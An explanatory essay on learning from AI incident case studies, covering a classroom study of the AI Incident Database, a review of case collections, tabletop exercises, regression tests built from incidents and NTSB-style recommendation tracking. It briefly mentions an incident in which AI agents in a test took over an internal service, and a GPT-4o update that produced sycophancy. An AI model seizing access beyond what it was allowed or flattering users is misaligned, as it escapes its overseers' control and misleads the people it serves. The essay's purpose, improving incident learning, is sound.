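Engineering teachers have long used famous failures, such as the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, to show students the harm a bad decision can cause. Few researchers have tested how much students learn from these cases. In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) ran the first classroom test of the AI Incident Database that they knew of.

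### One class with the AI Incident Database

The test took place in the 80-minute first lecture of a graduate elective on AI and society, which two of the three researchers helped to teach. Each student got a page of ten incidents, chose the one that caught their attention and answered six short questions about it, including who was responsible, who was harmed and how it was resolved. Teams of four then looked for a recent incident that was missing from the database and submitted a report on it. The class ended with a discussion of the database's limitations.

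Students filled in one questionnaire before the class and another within three days after it. 36 students completed at least one questionnaire, and 30 completed both. Two-thirds said the activity had made them more motivated to take the course, and the rest reported no change. Both questionnaires also asked which value was most urgent to address in the use of AI.

| Most urgent value | Students before | Students after |
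|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

The students' priorities moved towards safety and accountability, but 18 of the 30 gave the same answer both times. If the session had changed nothing, differences this large would still turn up 22% of the time by one statistical test and 34% by another. Feffer and colleagues describe these values as "somewhat close" to the usual threshold of 5%, though both are well above it. They also warn against generalising from the result or making causal claims, and note that such tests can need hundreds of participants.

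The study shows that the activity is practical and that students liked it. It had no control group, so it can't show that the database caused the change in motivation. Any good first lecture might have had the same effect. The students had also chosen a course on ethics, and some may have wanted to please teachers who were studying them. The questionnaires measured motivation and priorities, but not what students had learned about the incidents or how likely they thought such failures were. Nobody followed the students to see whether they later built safer systems.

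Even a real shift in priorities might partly reflect what the database contains. Of the 31 incidents students picked and researchers classified, 16 concerned safety. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the many reports of self-driving car accidents and similar failures influenced the students' answers. If so, students had learned about both AI and what journalists cover, and could not easily tell the two apart. A teacher can reduce this problem by explaining how incidents get into the database and by assigning a deliberate mix of them.

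Students also noticed how rarely the records described a remedy. When asked how their incident was resolved, nearly half said that it wasn't or that the outcome was unclear. One wrote that it was striking "how few incidents had been truly resolved". That may be right, but a company can also fix a fault without a newspaper reporting it.

### What a teacher has to add

Two years later, in *Learning about AI ethics from cases*, Knight, McGrath and colleagues (2025) examined whether the collections suit teaching. Their paper is a scoping review, which maps what exists without grading its quality. They compared the structure of 14 collections and looked more closely at 100 education cases from the roughly 2,000 cases in eight of those collections.

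Ten of the 14 collections had fields for harms, benefits or similar issues, but only one, a casebook by the technology company Fujitsu, referred explicitly to ethical principles. None had a field for the different ways the people involved saw the event, or for conflicts between principles. The education cases mostly concerned administration, such as admissions and exam monitoring, and only three dealt with teaching.

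Knight and colleagues then read the material on seven cases in which software evaluated teachers. The material on six of them discussed the lack of transparency, but there was little in the coverage about why schools had wanted the software. None of it compared these schools with others that had managed without such a system. Students who read only this material would easily condemn the decision to use the software but struggle to understand the reasons for it.

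The review did not test whether people learn from the collections, so it does not show how much these gaps matter in a classroom. But the gaps take little work to fill. A teacher using the case of the misranked heart-attack patient could add the hospital's original reasons for buying the system, a nurse's account of a busy evening, and an example of a hospital where the same system caused no known harm.

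### Running a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an emergency and decide what they would do, without touching any real systems. An incident timeline can serve as the script. A facilitator could build an exercise on the Hugging Face attack like this:

1. Pick three or four moments when somebody had a real choice, such as the alert of June 27 and the discovery on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service.
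2. For each moment, write a page containing only what the staff knew at the time, including any reasons to let the test continue.
3. Stop the story there. Before anyone speaks, each participant writes down a choice, a reason and an estimate of the chance of serious harm. This keeps the most senior person in the room from settling the matter.
4. Discuss the choices, reveal what the staff actually did, and move on to the next moment. If the group decided to stop the test, the facilitator explains that the real test continued and returns to the timeline.
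5. At the end, ask what information or authority would have made a better decision easier.

Participants expect a disaster, so they tend to stop everything at the first alert. To counter this, the facilitator can mix in a second timeline in which the alert was false and stopping the test wasted a week's work. She should also judge participants by their reasons, since a careless choice can turn out well.

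Governments have begun to use such exercises for AI. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry responded to a simulated security incident involving an AI system. Because the scenario was invented, it did not risk embarrassing a real company, but participants had no real decisions to compare with their own. The agency drew on this exercise and a second one to write a guide to sharing information about AI incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop discussed tabletop exercises about failures of AI agents.

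Some university teaching stays closer to real events. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (2020) describes a four-year doctoral programme in which students worked on two cases adapted from real research projects. The teachers encouraged them to explore the ethical problems as if they were the researchers. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), a paper on role-playing in group ethics teaching, cites a similar tool for companies, the Data Ethics Emergency Drill, in which a data science team acts out an invented emergency set in its own workplace.

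### Turning an incident into a test

Researchers can also use an incident to check whether newer systems would fail in the same way. For the hospital's ranking system, the work could go as follows:

1. Describe the failure as something a tester can observe. Here, the system gives a low rank to a patient with heart-attack symptoms whose blood-pressure reading is missing.
2. Write many versions of the situation, varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's age or the order of the notes.
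3. Add comparison cases. Some patients should have complete readings, and others should have a missing reading but only a sprained ankle. Otherwise a system could pass by ranking everyone as urgent.
4. Decide what counts as passing.
5. Run the test on the version that failed. If that version passes, the test has missed whatever caused the incident.
6. Run it on each new version, and keep some of the cases secret so that developers cannot tune the system to them.

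Even if a new version makes no mistakes on 200 independent cases, its true failure rate on such cases could still be as high as about 1.5%. When there are no mistakes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. Outsiders cannot carry out step 5 if the developer has deactivated the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

The self-driving car company Waymo provides a well-documented example, although it studied crashes between human drivers rather than AI incidents. In a 2021 paper, its engineers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017, then simulated each one with Waymo's software in place of one of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the person whose unexpected manoeuvre had started the crash. When it replaced the driver who had to react, it avoided 82% of the crashes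 and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind, as in the original crash.

Waymo can rerun the same crashes on every later version of its software, which makes the set more useful than a single reconstruction. But Waymo tested its own product, and human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only software makes, such as the tracking failure in Tempe. The sycophancy scores OpenAI introduced after the GPT-4o update are a closer match for AI incidents, since OpenAI used them to compare later models with an earlier one.

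Some researchers use incident records to score risks rather than to produce tests. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, used more than 1,200 incidents to define 29 groups of technical vulnerabilities. They score each group by likelihood and impact, then adjust the score for factors such as where an organisation uses the system. An organisation can use such scores to decide which vulnerabilities to examine first, but it would still have to test a new model to learn whether the model repeats an old failure.

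### Tracking recommendations

An obvious measure of success for a case study that makes recommendations is whether anyone acted on them. The NTSB, the agency that investigated the Tempe crash, has tracked this for its own recommendations since 1967. According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, each recommendation starts as "Open – Await Response" and stays open until the recipient acts, persuades the agency that the recommendation was mistaken, or refuses for good, or until events make it irrelevant. A promise to act does not close it. The table applies some of these statuses to recommendations from the hospital case.

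| Recommendation | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor: do not rank patients with missing readings | The vendor releases an update that does this, and the hospital confirms that it works | Closed – Acceptable Action |
| Hospital: list patients ranked without a reading every day | The hospital plans to start in March | Open – Acceptable Response |
| Hospital: re-examine everyone who has waited 30 minutes | The hospital has a second nurse check every low ranking instead, which achieves the same aim | Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action |
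| Regulator: require a retest after every update | The regulator says its existing rules are sufficient, and the writer disagrees | Open – Unacceptable Response |

According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the agency has issued over 15,800 recommendations. In 2025 it issued 131, closed 67 as acceptable and closed nine as unacceptable. Most closures concern recommendations from earlier years, because the process usually takes several years. The NTSB also counts a new recommendation once, however many organisations receive it, but counts closures separately for each recipient. Dividing 67 by 131 therefore doesn't give the share of 2025 recommendations that recipients carried out.

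Long-run figures are more informative. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) cites an earlier review of nearly 9,000 recommendations from 1967 to 1995, which found that recipients accepted and implemented over 80%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates this steady are probably cumulative, which would hide a year with low acceptance.

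An acceptance rate is a poor measure of how quickly recipients carry out recommendations. Roggow describes a proposal to measure the gap between a recommendation's due date and the date the recipient carried it out, but points out that investigators may have no power to set a due date. The process can take years. In September 2022, a seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people on board, after part of its tail controls came apart in flight because a small lock ring was missing. The manufacturer later changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they disassemble the part. The NTSB closed the related recommendation in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

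A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove that the recommendations made anyone safer. An agency could raise its rate by asking only for easy changes, and some recipients might have made the changes anyway. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, acknowledges in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* that the agency's full impact is hard to quantify "because we measure success in what does not occur".

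### Whether the failure comes back

Counting repeats of an incident seems a more direct way to see whether people have learned from it. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. The story spread around the world, and the incident was later added to the AI Incident Database. In 2021, Facebook's software labelled a video of Black men as being about primates. Feffer and colleagues list this pair and others, such as Tesla cars on Autopilot hitting stationary emergency vehicles in 2018 and a stationary roadworks vehicle in 2022.

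They blame such repeats largely on developers who don't know about earlier incidents. That seems unlikely for the image labels, because Google's mistake was one of the best-known AI failures. Meta's engineers may have known about it and had no test for it, or had a test that covered photos but not video. Knowing about a case helps only if somebody turns it into a test that the next product has to pass.

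Google's remedy gave other companies little to copy. In 2018 *Wired* reported that Google had stopped its photo service from labelling anything as a gorilla, even photos of gorillas. This prevented the same insult from recurring in that product, so a writer who counted repeats at Google would have recorded a success, but it did not show that the software had become better at recognising Black people.

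The result also depends on what counts as a repeat. Knight and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database calls an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as an earlier one. Meta used a different system, so its mistake would not count as a variant. To find out whether an industry has learned from a case, a writer needs a broader definition that covers the same mechanism and harm at any company. As with any count of incidents, she also needs a measure of how much the systems are used.

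A single repeat shows that a well-known case isn't always enough to prevent similar incidents. The case may still have had an effect, because other companies may have tested their software after 2015 and quietly fixed the same fault.

When failures are rare, precautions are easier to measure than repeat failures. Suppose 40 hospitals use the ranking system. A regulator sends the case study to 20 of them at random and to the rest six months later. Before the second mailing, it checks how many in each group retested the system after its latest update. If 14 in the first group did and six in the second, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. The regulator would have good evidence that the case study changed what hospitals do, though it would still have to show that retesting prevents injuries.

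### Whether readers judge the risk better

A case study can also succeed by correcting its readers' beliefs. To measure this, a researcher could ask readers how many of 1,000 heart-attack patients the system will leave waiting for hours, and repeat the question after they read the case and again a month later. A second group would answer the same question but read a plain description of the system instead, so the researcher could separate the effect of the case from the effect of being asked.

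The accuracy of readers' estimates matters more here than how much they change. If the true figure is 4 in 1,000, a reader who moves from 1 to 5 has improved their estimate, while a reader who moves from 1 to 100 has made it worse. Where nobody knows the true figure, a good case study should leave readers unsure of their estimates, which the researcher can check by asking how confident they are.

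The experiments on legislators measured clicks, reactions and intentions, and the classroom study measured motivation and priorities, so neither answers this question. The table shows what exists for AI and what seems to be missing. Unpublished work inside companies may fill some of the gaps.

| Measure | What exists for AI | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' motivation and priorities | One small classroom study without a control group | A larger study with a control group |
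| Readers' risk estimates | Experiments on stories and statistics about other subjects | A test with an AI incident, including a later follow-up |
| Decisions in an exercise | Exercises and role-play, mostly with invented or adapted cases | Evidence that participants decide better in a later incident |
| Recommendations carried out | Companies' own announcements and scattered press reports | A public register of recommendations from AI case studies, with statuses like the NTSB's |
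| Recurrence | Lists of similar incidents and the "variant" category | Rates that account for use, and comparisons with organisations that did not see the case |
| Newer systems' results on a test based on the incident | Some tests, often run by the developer | Independent tests that first reproduce the original failure |

Researchers have begun to study what follows an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database, concentrating on cases that drew a public response. It focuses more on how developers, users, victims and lawmakers behave afterwards than on technical failures. But a company may respond to an incident without having read a case study about it, so its response doesn't necessarily show that the case study had an effect.

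A writer can start closing that gap without a research budget. She can number her recommendations, address each one to a named organisation, and ask those organisations after six and twelve months what they have done. She should publish the answers alongside the case, including any refusals, note which organisations did not reply, and ask for evidence before marking a recommendation as complete.
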